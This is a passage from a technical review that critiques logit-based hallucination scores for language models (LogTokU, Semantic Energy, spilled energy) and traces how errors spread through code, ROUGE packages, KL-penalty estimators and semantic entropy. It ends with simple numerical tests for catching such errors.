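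The score ranks answers about as well as perplexity does. Averaged over the eight question sets, its AUROC was 0.665 for Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.660 for perplexity, and 0.678 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 0.674. The researchers used the same 500 answers to build each reference distribution and to measure the AUROC, so even these small gains may not carry over to new answers.

These figures come from a version that builds the reference from all the answers, including the hallucinated ones. It beat the version that uses only correct answers in 78.8 percent of comparisons, usually by a tiny margin. Using the correctness labels therefore did not improve the ranking, although the test's interpretation depends on them.

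## Logits read as evidence or energy: scores that depend on an arbitrary constant

Softmax keeps the differences between logits but discards their overall level. That level is the free constant from the first section, which can take any value without changing any probability. Several recent papers nevertheless treat it as a sign of how much the model knows. They argue that token probabilities omit this information, so they compute hallucination scores from the raw logits.

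### The argument for absolute strength

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most likely first name, "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. The model knows many presidents, and any of them would be a correct answer, so the low probability doesn't reflect a lack of knowledge.

Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that softmax hides how much evidence a model has accumulated. Suppose a model's training data contained one question three times, with the answers a, b and c, and another question 3,000 times, with the same three answers. The model might give each answer a probability of one third for both questions. They expect the logits to be higher for the second question, because the model has accumulated more evidence.

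Their score, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), treats the K largest logits as the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and its parameters behave like counts: the larger their total α₀, the more firmly they settle the probabilities. LogTokU computes two numbers for each token:

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (α_k + 1),

aleatoric uncertainty = −Σ (α_k / α₀) (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)).

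Here ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Epistemic uncertainty is meant to show a lack of knowledge and falls as the total evidence rises. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy under the Dirichlet distribution and is meant to be high when several tokens would be suitable. A token's reliability is 1 divided by the product of these two uncertainties, and an answer's reliability is the average over its least reliable tokens.

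On TruthfulQA, with an automatic text-similarity measure as the grader, LogTokU had AUROCs of 0.697 to 0.798 for six LLaMA models and beat ordinary token entropy by 0.055 on average. With a language model as the grader, the average advantage was 0.028. The advantage also depends on how many tokens are averaged. For LLaMA-2 13B, it was 0.073 with the 25 least reliable tokens and 0.003 with all of them.

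### Two scores based on energy

Physicists describe a system's states by their energies, and states with lower energy are more probable. The formula for a state's probability has the same form as softmax, with the negative energy in place of the logit. Two other scores are based on this analogy.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, wanted to repair a weakness of semantic entropy, which is 0 whenever all the sampled answers share a meaning, even if they are all wrong. This is a real problem. On a set of Chinese factual questions, Qwen3-8B was wrong 44 percent of the time when its answers all agreed. Their score for a group of answers is

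U = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the answer's tokens),

where the sum runs over the answers in the group and n is the number of answers drawn. A lower value is supposed to mean a more reliable answer. In four combinations of model and question set, the AUROC was 0.748 to 0.810, compared with 0.696 to 0.774 for semantic entropy. On the questions where all the answers agreed, it was 0.589 to 0.667, compared with 0.5.

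Any score that is the same for every question also gets 0.5, so semantic entropy, the only baseline, was very easy to beat. Semantic entropy loses the information after the softmax, when the program rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add to 1, so the softmax does not cause the 0.5. The natural baseline would be the same formula with log probabilities in place of logits.

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare two successive steps. Let z_i(x_i) be the logit of the token the model wrote at step i, and let L_i be the logarithm of the softmax denominator at that step, log Σ exp(z_i(y)). The spilled energy is

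ΔE = L_{i+1} − z_i(x_i).

(The paper also prints this with the opposite sign. The version here follows its definitions of the two energies, and fits its finding that wrong answers score higher.)

A token's conditional probability is the probability of the text up to and including the token, divided by the probability of the text before it. Minut and colleagues treat the softmax numerator as the first probability and the denominator as the second. The probability of the text up to x_i then appears twice, as the numerator at step i and as the denominator at step i + 1. They conclude that the two values should be equal, so ΔE should be zero, and that a difference is a sign of error. They also test a one-step score, the marginal energy −L.

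Over nine benchmarks and four versions of LLaMA-3 and Mistral, spilled energy had an average AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.561 for the raw logit and 0.637 for classifiers trained on the models' hidden states, mostly with data from other tasks. Spilled energy needs no training, but a program first has to find the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about Italy's capital. Without this step, it gives false alarms on punctuation and on words that open a sentence.

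### Identical predictions with different scores

Softmax gives two candidate tokens with logits (3, 1) probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The logits (13, 11) give exactly the same probabilities, but LogTokU scores the two cases very differently.

| | Logits (3, 1) | Logits (13, 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Total evidence | 4 | 24 |
| Average probabilities under the Dirichlet | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.54, 0.46 |
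| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Reliability | 6.5 | 19.4 |

The constant affects both kinds of uncertainty that LogTokU is supposed to separate. The Dirichlet distribution's average token probabilities also differ from the model's probabilities. As the constant grows, the Dirichlet averages approach one half each, whatever the model predicts.

A model could really have such logits. A token's logit is w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is the token's row in the output matrix. If someone adds the same vector u to every row, each logit rises by u·h. The increase is the same for all tokens at a given position, so no probability changes. It differs between positions, however, because h does. (If the model uses the same matrix to read its input, the output step needs its own copy first.)

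Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0) for one question, with logits (3, 1), and (0, 1) for another, with logits (6, 4). The second question appears to have more evidence behind it, because its logits sum to 10 and the first question's sum to 4. Adding u = (10, −5) to every row of the output matrix changes the logits to (13, 11) and (1, −1), so the sums become 24 for the first question and 0 for the second. The second question also no longer has a valid Dirichlet distribution, because the parameters must be positive. The edited model would still write the same text with the same probabilities as the original, so the reversed ranking doesn't reflect a difference in knowledge between the two models.

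### Where the constant cancels

The three methods use the logits differently, so adding a constant to the logits can affect each method differently. The effect also depends on whether the constant is the same everywhere or varies with the text.

Adding c to each of the K logits used by LogTokU raises the total evidence by Kc. If c is the same at every token position, the epistemic uncertainty values change but rank the tokens in the same order, while the ranking by reliability may change. Logits of (3, 1), which favour one token, give a reliability of 6.55, and logits of (3, 3), which favour neither, give 6.49. Adding 10 to all four logits changes the reliabilities to 19.4 and 20.8, so the even split now scores as more reliable.

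Adding a constant c to every logit lowers a group's Semantic Energy score by c times the group's share of the answers. Suppose all five answers to one question agree and have an average logit of 12, while three of five answers to another question agree and have an average logit of 22. The scores are −12 and −13.2, so the second question looks safer. Adding 10 to every logit changes the scores to −22 and −19.2, so the first looks safer. With a large enough constant, the score ranks questions by the size of the group. When all the answers to each question agree, the share is always 1, so adding the same constant to every question doesn't change their ranking, but adding a constant that varies between questions can.

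Spilled energy is more robust to the arbitrary constant. If the constant is c_i at one step and c_{i+1} at the next, ΔE changes by c_{i+1} − c_i, so the constant cancels if it is the same at every step but not if it depends on the text, as u·h does.

| | Same constant everywhere | Constant that varies with the text |
|---|---|---|
| LogTokU, epistemic uncertainty | Changes; token order stays | Order can change |
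| LogTokU, reliability | Order can change | Order can change |
| Semantic Energy | Order can change | Order can change |
| Marginal energy | Changes; token order stays | Order can change |
| Spilled energy | No change | Order can change |
| Log probability | No change | No change |

The last two rows are closely related. The logit z_i(x_i) equals log P(x_i) + L_i, so

ΔE = −log P(x_i) + (L_{i+1} − L_i).

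Spilled energy is the token's negative log probability plus the change in L from one step to the next. Adding a constant to every logit at one position doesn't change what the model writes, but it changes L there by the same amount, so the change in L between steps can take any value. For example, a program that converts logits to log probabilities makes L zero at every step, so spilled energy equals −log P(x_i). If another program then added the log probability of all the text so far to those log probabilities, the chosen token's logit would equal the next step's L, and spilled energy would be zero for every token of every answer, true or false.

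So the rules of probability do not imply that spilled energy should be zero. They fix the ratio of numerator to denominator at each step, but do not link the denominator at one step to the numerator at the step before. Minut and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the architecture or the training loss forces the two to be equal. Their score is also inconsistent with its rationale. If zero is correct, −2 is as large an error as 2, but the score keeps the sign, so −2 counts as more reliable.

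### What might fix the constant in practice

In practice, nobody edits output matrices in this way. A trained model's logits are definite numbers, and a score computed from them is as reproducible as any other. The level of the logits could therefore be informative in a particular model, but only measurements on that model can show this, and a threshold chosen for one model would mean nothing for another.

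Ma, Chen and colleagues anticipate the objection, using the logits (20, 18) and (30, 28) as their example. They answer that training controls the level of the logits. They split the usual training loss, minus the log probability of the correct token, into several terms. One is the loss used in evidential deep learning, where researchers train a network to output evidence, and the others are supposed to restrain the logits. If the first token is correct, the evidential term is 0.41 for logits (3, 1) and 0.62 for (13, 11), so it does depend on the level. But the remaining terms come to −0.28 and −0.49, so the total, which is all that training uses, is 0.13 in both cases.

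They also offer a theorem that each training step raises the total evidence. With learning rate η, a step raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − P), where P is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's logit by η times its own probability. These changes sum to zero over the whole vocabulary. If the correct token is among the top K, the total for the top K rises by η times the probability of all the tokens outside it. This is a gain relative to the other tokens, so it also shows up in the probabilities. The same calculation counters the example with 3 and 3,000 repetitions, because once a, b and c each have a third of the probability, further examples with the same mix of answers barely change the logits on average.

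Ma, Pan and colleagues more cautiously concede that "logits are not strictly equivalent to energy" because the training loss does not depend on what they call the scale of the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit does leave the loss unchanged, but the loss depends on scale in the usual sense, since doubling all the logits changes the probabilities. They suggest that logits resemble energies only because of how researchers initialize and regularize the network.

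This is plausible, and it would imply that the average logit at every position is about zero, because the average row of the output matrix would be about zero. In ordinary gradient descent, the update to each token's row is proportional to h times the difference between the token's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. The probabilities and the targets both add to 1, so the updates add to zero and the average row doesn't change. It starts close to zero, because the average of 100,000 random rows is about 300 times shorter than a typical row. Weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights, moves it even closer to zero.

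If the average logit is always zero, the constant is fixed, but the raw logits contain no information that softmax discards. Each token's logit then equals its log probability minus the average log probability over the whole vocabulary, so anyone with the full list of probabilities can compute it. In practice, the average row of the output matrix can drift during training, because common optimizers scale the step for each weight separately and many models use the same matrix for input and output. The formulas don't determine whether this drift tracks knowledge, which remains an open question.

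### Evidence that the scores work

A final defense of these scores is that they do separate right answers from wrong ones, and the results for marginal energy give this some support. Marginal energy depends fully on the constant, yet its average AUROC for the base version of Mistral was 0.772, higher than the 0.739 for spilled energy.

The direction of the effect is unstable, though. Minut and colleagues score an answer by either the smallest or the largest value over its tokens. On the film-review benchmark IMDB, the answer is evidently a single token, because the largest, average and last values all give the same AUROC. The smallest value should give it too, but for the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3, the smallest marginal energy gives an AUROC of 0.144 and the largest gives 0.856. These two AUROCs add to 1 for every model tested, so the two versions must use opposite signs. Choosing between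 them therefore also means choosing whether a high energy counts for or against an answer, and the researchers preferred the smallest value because it gave the best results on these same benchmarks.

The choice also affects the raw-logit baseline. The main table reports only its "largest" version, which averaged 0.569 for the base LLaMA-3. An appendix shows that the "smallest" version reached 0.726, beating spilled energy's 0.687. The appendix does not list that version for the other LLaMA and Mistral models.

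Spilled energy is minus the log probability plus a term that contains the constant, so the most needed comparison is with log probability. Neither the main results nor the arithmetic tests include it. In the arithmetic tests, the researchers added random errors to the answers to 13-digit sums. Spilled energy separated the correct sums from the altered ones better than raw logits did, even when the error was at most 10. But a model that can add will also give a wrong digit a low probability, so the result does not show that the change in L helped.

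### The recentring test

Recomputing each score on the same answers with centred logits would show how much of its performance comes from the constant. Centring subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary from every logit at each position. This is the same as subtracting the average row of the output matrix from every row, so it changes no probability. It also removes any constant added to all the logits, including one that depends on the text, so models that make the same predictions get the same centred score.

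If recentring the logits leaves the AUROC unchanged, the constant contributed nothing, and the score used only information already in the probabilities. If the AUROC falls, the constant carried information in that model, and the next step would be to test other models. If it rises, the constant was noise. A second comparison, with log probabilities in place of logits, would show whether the recentred score is better than the standard one. Recentred logits suit LogTokU better than log probabilities do, because the top logits are nearly always above the average and so stay positive, whereas log probabilities are never positive.

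The test needs no new answers and very little computation, but it requires the full set of logits at each position, not just the chosen token's logit. The papers that introduced the three methods do not report this test.

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) ran a closely related test in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, though on scientific hypotheses rather than hallucination. For each of 1,323 papers, they gave a model the background and research question and scored 16 candidate hypotheses, including the paper's own. They scored every candidate twice, by its average log probability per token and by its average raw logit. The table shows how often the paper's own hypothesis ranked first. Guessing would put it first 6 percent of the time.

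| | Log probability (%) | Raw logit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.2 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 27.8 | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.6 | 26.3 |
| Phi-4 | 32.7 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.2 | 13.5 |
| All seven | 33.1 | 32.8 |

The raw logit did much better than log probability for three models and worse for the other four. All seven models put the right hypothesis first for 167 papers when scored by log probability, but for only three papers when scored by raw logit. Using the raw logit helped one model by 21 points and hurt another by 22, which should not happen if the level of the logits measured knowledge in general. Rajwal and colleagues conjecture that Gemma 2 does badly because it passes its logits through a function that limits their size.

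The gain for the smallest Llama is too large to dismiss, but its source is unclear. The two scores differ by the average of L, which is the average logit plus an amount that the probabilities determine. Only the average logit contains the arbitrary constant. Separating the effects of these two parts would require a third column, with recentred logits. The researchers also point out that the real hypotheses may be better written than the alternatives, so the raw logit may reflect style.

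### Later papers that rely on absolute logits

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that softmax removes the absolute scale of the evidence. It credits the LogTokU paper, with which it shares authors, with mathematical evidence that logits represent uncertainty more accurately than probabilities. Commercial models do not reveal their logits, so Cui and colleagues train a small open model to imitate the commercial model's answers and apply the LogTokU formulas to the small model's logits.

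The earlier paper warned that LogTokU cannot be used in a very similar case, that of distilled models, because their logits do not carry the strength of the evidence. Distilled models learn to copy a larger model's probabilities, while the small model here learns from sampled text, so the exclusion may not strictly apply. Even so, the small model's logits include a constant that depends on its own training, and there is no reason for that constant to match GPT-4's.

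The results suggest that the small model's scores mostly measure how hard the question is for the small model itself. On GPT-4's answers to TruthfulQA, their AUROC was already 0.778 before the model was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers, and 0.808 afterward. Cui and colleagues also tested LogTokU, which is supposed to recover information that entropy cannot contain, directly on two open models and three sets of questions. It beat token entropy by 0.049 to 0.086 in three of the six comparisons and was within 0.01 of it in the others.

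Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, make a similar argument about image classifiers. They call −L the free energy and state as a proposition that it validly measures the model's lack of knowledge, because it is proportional to the negative log of the probability density the model implies for the image. But they obtain that density by exponentiating L and normalizing, so the proposition is true by definition. A classifier's predictions determine how likely each label is for a given image, but not how likely the image itself is. Adding a different constant to each image's logits would change the density but leave the predictions the same.

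They illustrate the argument with two images. The classifier gives its top label a probability of 1.0 for an easy image and 0.998 for a hard one that it gets wrong, while the values of L are 32.5 and 14.1. The two probabilities are close on an ordinary scale but may be far apart as odds. A probability of 0.998 means odds of about 500 to 1, and one that rounds to 1.0 can mean odds of millions to one, so the log-odds might separate the two images as well as L does.

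The dependence on the constant does less harm in this method than in a hallucination score. Conformal classification returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and it sets its threshold using examples whose correct labels are known. The guarantee holds however the labels are scored, so a poor score only makes the sets larger than necessary. With a 95 percent guarantee on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, weighting by free energy reduced the average set from 6.9 labels to 6.5 with one standard method and from 8.2 to 6.2 with another. Subtracting the average logit from L would show whether those reductions depend on the constant.

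## How the errors pass from one paper to the next

Cui and colleagues took the claim that raw logits measure a model's knowledge from earlier work and cited it as an established fact. Other errors have spread through copied code, shared names and baselines. How easily an error spreads depends partly on where it appears, because a reader can check a printed formula but may never open the code.

### The seven cases side by side

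| Case | Kind of fault | Where it lies | Can it reorder answers? | Who reported it, and how long after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Mislabelled: "likelihood" for log-likelihood | Description | No, if the program uses logarithms | No known report |
| DoLa | Code mismatch: reversed divergence | Hugging Face's code | Yes, by changing the layer | No known report |
| Visual contrastive decoding | Doubtful explanation of a valid formula | Description | No arithmetic error | Yin and colleagues, about a year |
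| Semantic entropy | Wrong estimator: equal weights | Formula and code | Yes | Aichberger and colleagues, 16 months |
| Length normalization | Averages used as probabilities | Formula | Yes, if lengths differ | Lau and colleagues, for their own score, in the same paper; no known report for the two entropy scores |
| Token-level detectors | Wrong estimator: missing tokens and word endings | Formula | Yes | Several papers disclose the missing tokens themselves; two 2024 papers reported the word endings |
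| Raw logits | Meaningless operation: arbitrary constant | Formula and description | Yes | The original papers acknowledge part of the problem |

Semantic entropy is the only case with both a clear mathematical error and a clear date of discovery. Kuhn and colleagues published the estimator in February 2023, and Aichberger and colleagues reported the fault in June 2024. Disclosing a weakness doesn't always stop a claim from spreading. The LogTokU paper discusses the arbitrary constant, but Cui and colleagues repeated its conclusion without mentioning that doubt.

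### Code, names and baselines

Errors pass most directly through copied code. Aichberger and colleagues found the equal weights in the program that Kuhn and colleagues had released, so anyone who ran that program as a baseline got the faulty score, regardless of the formula in their paper. On TriviaQA with the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, the faulty version had an AUROC of 0.824 and the corrected one 0.838, so a new method scoring 0.83 would have looked like an improvement only against the faulty version.

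Two programs can contain the same error without a common source. For example, two programmers could independently swap the arguments of PyTorch's KL function because their order is unusual.

An error in a shared software library spreads to people who never see the formula. There is no known audit of libraries that compute hallucination scores. The nearest evidence concerns conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples with known answers. With 50 examples and a 90 percent guarantee, the threshold must be the 46th smallest score, because 0.9 × 51 is 45.9, which is rounded up. But a programmer who passes 0.9 to the standard quantile function in NumPy, a numerical library, gets a value between the 45th and 46th scores, at position 45.1.

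*A level is not a rank* (Lalakiya, 2026) examined 39 places in ten packages that make such a conversion. All seven implementations for tabular data reached the required rank. In the forecasting library darts, the intervals contained the true value exactly as often as they should have at three of the tested calibration sizes, but 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points less often than they should have at three others. A test at one of the first three sizes would not have revealed the problem. Lalakiya reported the defects to the maintainers, who had accepted fixes for six of the 19 targets by mid-November 2026.

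Errors can also spread when a definition and its estimator share a name. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes the original semantic entropy as weighting each group by the likelihood of its answers, which is true of Kuhn and colleagues' definition but not of their estimator. The paper adds that McCabe and colleagues showed both common approximations to be too low. A reader could easily conclude that a baseline from 2023 is also too low, when it can be much too high.

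The correction was easy to miss. Aichberger and colleagues' title and abstract are about a new way of sampling answers. They report results for both versions of the estimator and call the old one "improper" in the main text, but they explain why only in an appendix. Someone who looked up only the 2023 paper would have no reason to read an appendix to a paper about something else.

People have little reason to look for errors in a formula that gets a good AUROC. In that comparison on TriviaQA, the faulty formula beat all three token-based methods tested alongside it. Tuning may have helped, because Aichberger and colleagues chose the best of five sampling temperatures for each dataset, and a suitable temperature can partly compensate for a bad formula. In the 2024 *Nature* paper from OATML, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691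 for an entropy that ignores meaning, and counting answers worked about as well as using their probabilities. At least three formulas can therefore produce an AUROC near 0.8, so people can't tell from such a score which one a program computes.

### ROUGE, the best-measured precedent

The best measurements of how far faulty programs can spread come from research on ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between a model's text and a reference text. Researchers have used ROUGE for two decades to evaluate summaries, captions and answers. For *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) collected 110,689 entries from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, and five other machine learning venues. Grusky used automated searches and manual review of the available texts to identify 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores, then examined the code for 831 of them.

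Only 5 percent of the papers listed their ROUGE settings, and 35 percent cited the program they had used. Grusky then ran 17 unofficial packages on about 13,000 news articles, using the first three sentences of each as its summary, and compared the scores with those of the original program. All but one package had errors. Of the papers that cited a program, 755 (76 percent) cited one with errors and 244 cited a correct one.

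One widely copied error was a single number. A package developed at Microsoft combines precision and recall as

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (recall + β² × precision),

with β = 1.2 instead of 1. The package's history suggests that a programmer confused two options of the original program. A comment beside the number attributes it to a discussion with one of ROUGE's early researchers, which would have reassured anyone who did read the code. In Grusky's test, this raised ROUGE-L, the variant based on the longest shared sequence of words, by 1.21 points. The average difference between the five leading summarization models was 0.53. At least 221 papers cite the package.

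The wrong β can also change how systems rank. When β is 1, a system with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.3 ties with one that has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.5, since both score 0.375. When β is 1.2, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.39.

A package can also change while keeping the same name. After August 2020, files2rouge began removing word endings by default, so that "run" and "running" would match. The published scores for BART, a language model, apparently came from an earlier version, and the current version doesn't reproduce them.

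To show how much the choice of software could matter, Grusky looked for a faulty package and settings that would raise the score of the three-sentence baseline. Its score on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose from 40.3 to 73.9, while the best real model scored 47.8. Grusky chose the settings to produce an extreme result, so this is not a typical error.

ROUGE also affects the evidence about hallucination scores, because Aichberger and colleagues used ROUGE-L to grade the answers. In Google's popular package, the default ROUGE-L disagreed with the original program on 97 percent of the summaries, while a second version in the package agreed on all of them. The two versions handle separate sentences differently, so the error probably matters less for one-sentence answers. A paper that grades answers with "ROUGE-L" should still identify the program it used.

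### What the audit could not determine

Grusky could not establish how many published results are wrong. Of the papers reviewed, 1,835 did not cite the program they used. The estimate that more than 2,000 papers used faulty software assumes that these papers relied on it as often as the others did. Grusky also tested current versions of the packages, which may differ from the versions used for the published scores, and did not test programs written for a single paper. A wrong score also does not necessarily change a paper's conclusion.

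The same paper makes a misleading comparison with other sciences. Grusky compares the 20 percent of ROUGE papers that met basic reporting criteria with the 39 percent of psychology studies that other researchers had successfully reproduced. But meeting the criteria only means that a paper gives enough detail to attempt a reproduction, while the 39 percent is the share of attempted reproductions that succeeded.

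There is little evidence that reporting has improved since Grusky's audit. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, examined 110 papers from two 2023 conferences. Of the papers that used ROUGE, 62.6 percent gave no details of the implementation, close to the 65 percent in Grusky's sample that cited no program. The two percentages use slightly different definitions, and the 2023 papers appeared too early to reflect the audit. No later count for ROUGE is known.

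Schmidtová and colleagues also recorded why researchers chose each metric. The papers gave no reason for 76.9 percent of the uses, and for another 10.3 percent, the reason was that earlier work had used the metric. These habits would help keep a faulty program in use.

Newer evaluation software still handles failures inconsistently. *Rollout Cards* (2026) compares 50 popular repositories for testing and training AI agents. When a reward calculation fails, one library records a reward of zero, while another marks the value as missing. OpenAI's evaluation library converts some unreadable verdicts from a judging model into fixed scores, whereas a library from the UK's AI Safety Institute reports errors by default. Either choice may be reasonable, but two papers that use different libraries can report different results for the same behavior.

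Published corrections were also rare. Grusky found only nine recorded retractions in the whole collection, and none of the five machine learning venues had a formal policy for corrections or retractions. Lalakiya's six accepted fixes suggest that errors can be easier to correct in maintained software than in papers, although fixing the software does not update results already published.

### A penalty with the wrong gradient

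A closer mathematical parallel comes from reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers, receives rewards and adjusts its probabilities. To keep the model from changing too much, many training methods subtract a penalty proportional to KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the model in training and π_ref is usually the model it started as. There are far too many possible answers to compute the divergence exactly, so programs estimate it from sampled answers y. Two common estimators are

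K1 = log (π(y) / π_ref(y)),

K3 = K1 + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1.

Both give the right divergence on average. But training requires its gradient, which shows how the penalty changes when the model's parameters change. Many programs obtain it by differentiating the estimate. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this is generally wrong, because changing the model also changes which answers it samples. For either estimator K, the correct gradient is

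average of ∇K + average of K ∇log π(y),

and differentiating the estimate gives only the first term. For K1, that term averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the model. For K3, it is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two distributions swapped, as in the DoLa code.

Suppose that there are two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. These are the gradients with respect to the difference between the trained model's two logits:

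| Trained model's probability for the first answer | Correct | From K1 | From K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0497 | 0 | 0.0500 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

K3 is almost exactly right while the models are close, but its gradient is twice the correct one when the probability reaches 0.90. Even the size of the gradient is accidental, because the extra term, π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1, averages to zero, and doubling it would double the gradient without changing the average estimate.

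Tang and Munos traced these mistakes to two open-source training projects, TRL and Open Instruct, and to the published pseudocode for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method used to train DeepSeek-R1. They also cite later papers that borrowed the same design. Another group independently noticed that K3 reverses the divergence but treated this as a choice of penalty, while Tang and Munos call it a bug. Both views can be reasonable, depending on whether a paper states that the reversal is intentional.

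The error mattered little in one of their experiments but a lot in another. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, it stayed close to its starting point, and differentiating K3 gave similar results to using the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models were far apart. Using the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while differentiating K3 made little progress.

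*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) names four public code projects affected by incorrect gradients, including TRL and VeRL, and lists the settings that give the correct gradient in three libraries. It also tests each estimator in the reward and in the loss, the quantity that the program differentiates. K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward, but it often made training unstable in the loss. K3 made training collapse in the reward. GRPO uses K3 in the loss, which trained smoothly, and this may be why so few people questioned it.

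K1 in the reward still gave better models than K3 in the loss. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative improvement was 6 percent on mathematics tests and 19 percent on science tests outside the training material. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the relative improvements were 16 and 4 percent. Part of the difference may come from the strength of the penalty rather than its direction. Both versions used the same multiplier, but the example with two answers shows that the same multiplier can produce a stronger push with K3, and stronger penalties lowered performance in these experiments. K1 in the reward also did better in a separate training setup with a tenth of that multiplier, so strength may not be the whole explanation.

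### When ranking makes an error harmless

If people use a score only to rank answers, an error doesn't matter when it changes every score by the same increasing function, as the first section explained. Hugging Face's averaging over the vocabulary in DoLa is harmless for this reason. The errors from missing word endings nearly cancel over a whole answer, but they can change which individual words a detector flags.

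The argument fails when the size of the error differs between answers, as it can with the 2023 semantic entropy formula, length normalization and raw logits. It also fails for DoLa, where the reversed divergence can change the selected layer and therefore the next word.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which proposes a way to make a model's answers more varied, gives a careful version of the defense. It estimates semantic entropy by counting answers and states that the estimate is too low on average, but argues that this bias depends mainly on the number of answers, which is the same for every method it compares.

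But the bias also depends on how many meanings there are and how the probability is divided among them. Suppose one method produces six equally likely meanings, while another produces one meaning half the time and divides the other half evenly among 100 more. The true entropies are 1.79 and 3.00, so the second method is more varied. With ten answers from each, the average estimates are 1.49 and 1.46, which makes the first method look slightly more varied. Such a reversal may be rare in practice, but it can happen even when both methods use the same number of answers.

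An error that barely changes the ranking of answers can still change how methods rank against each other. On CoQA and TriviaQA, correcting semantic entropy improved its results only slightly, but that was enough to put it ahead of SAR in all eight comparisons instead of three.

A harmless error can also become harmful when someone uses the formula for a new purpose. K3 failed once the two models were very different. The 2023 semantic entropy formula worked tolerably on short answers, but it did worse than chance for most of the models on TruthfulQA, where the answers are whole sentences.

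## Checks that would catch the errors

Four short tests would expose the mathematical errors in most of the seven cases. They run in seconds on made-up numbers and need no graded answers, so a reviewer can run them as easily as a score's author can.

### Four tests

The sum test checks whether the numbers that a method treats as probabilities form a distribution.

```
p = the values treated as probabilities,
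    before any softmax or rescaling
check: no value in p is negative
check: the values in p add to 1
```

The test has to come before softmax or rescaling, because those steps would hide the problem. The difference between two distributions fails the test. So do five token probabilities that add to 0.6, and the length-normalized probabilities from an earlier example, which added to 512.

The shift test checks whether a score depends on the arbitrary constant in the logits.

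```
for each set of logits (one per model, layer or image):
    for each position in the answer:
        add a new random number to every logit
check: the score has not changed
```

The random numbers must differ between positions and between models. If the tester added the same number everywhere, the leftover constants in spilled energy and in Luo and Chen's method for shortening reasoning would cancel, and both would pass. If a score fails, recentring the logits shows whether the constant matters in practice.

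The toy-model test compares an estimate with the exact answer on a model so small that a program can list all its outputs.

```
p = a small distribution over meanings
exact = -sum(p * log(p))
for n in 3, 10, 100:
    repeat 10,000 times:
        draw n answers from p and compute the estimate
    print n and the average estimate
check: the averages approach exact as n grows
```

The code test compares a program with the printed formula on random inputs. For DoLa's choice of layer, it would look like this:

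```
repeat 1,000 times:
    P, Q = two random distributions
    M = (P + Q) / 2
    expected = (sum(P * log(P / M)) + sum(Q * log(Q / M))) / 2
    check: the program's value for P and Q equals expected
```

The tester should write out the expected value by hand, because calling the same library function could put the same swapped arguments on both sides of the comparison. The inputs should include some very small probabilities, because a test with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept the reversed formula when the two distributions are similar. The test would also flag harmless mismatches, such as Hugging Face's averaging over the vocabulary, so a person still has to judge which mismatches matter.

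### The toy-model test worked in full

Suppose a toy model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B, which has a different meaning, with probability 0.2. The exact entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. A sample of three answers can contain A zero, one, two or three times, so we can calculate each formula's average without random sampling.

| Answers drawn | Chance | 2023 formula (average over groups) | Average over answers | Entropy of the counts |
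|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three A | 0.512 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Two A, one B | 0.384 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| One A, two B | 0.096 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| Three B | 0.008 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

In the second row, the 2023 semantic entropy formula weights A and B equally, so it returns the midpoint of 0.223 and 1.609. Averaging over answers instead counts A twice.

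Only the average over answers equals the exact entropy, but a real program cannot compute it. The count-based estimate is too low. Three answers are too few to tell whether the estimator is wrong or just needs more data, but larger samples settle this. The last row of the next table shows the version that weights groups by probability and mistakenly counts a repeated answer every time it appears.

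| Average estimate (exact value 0.50) | 3 answers | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Average over answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
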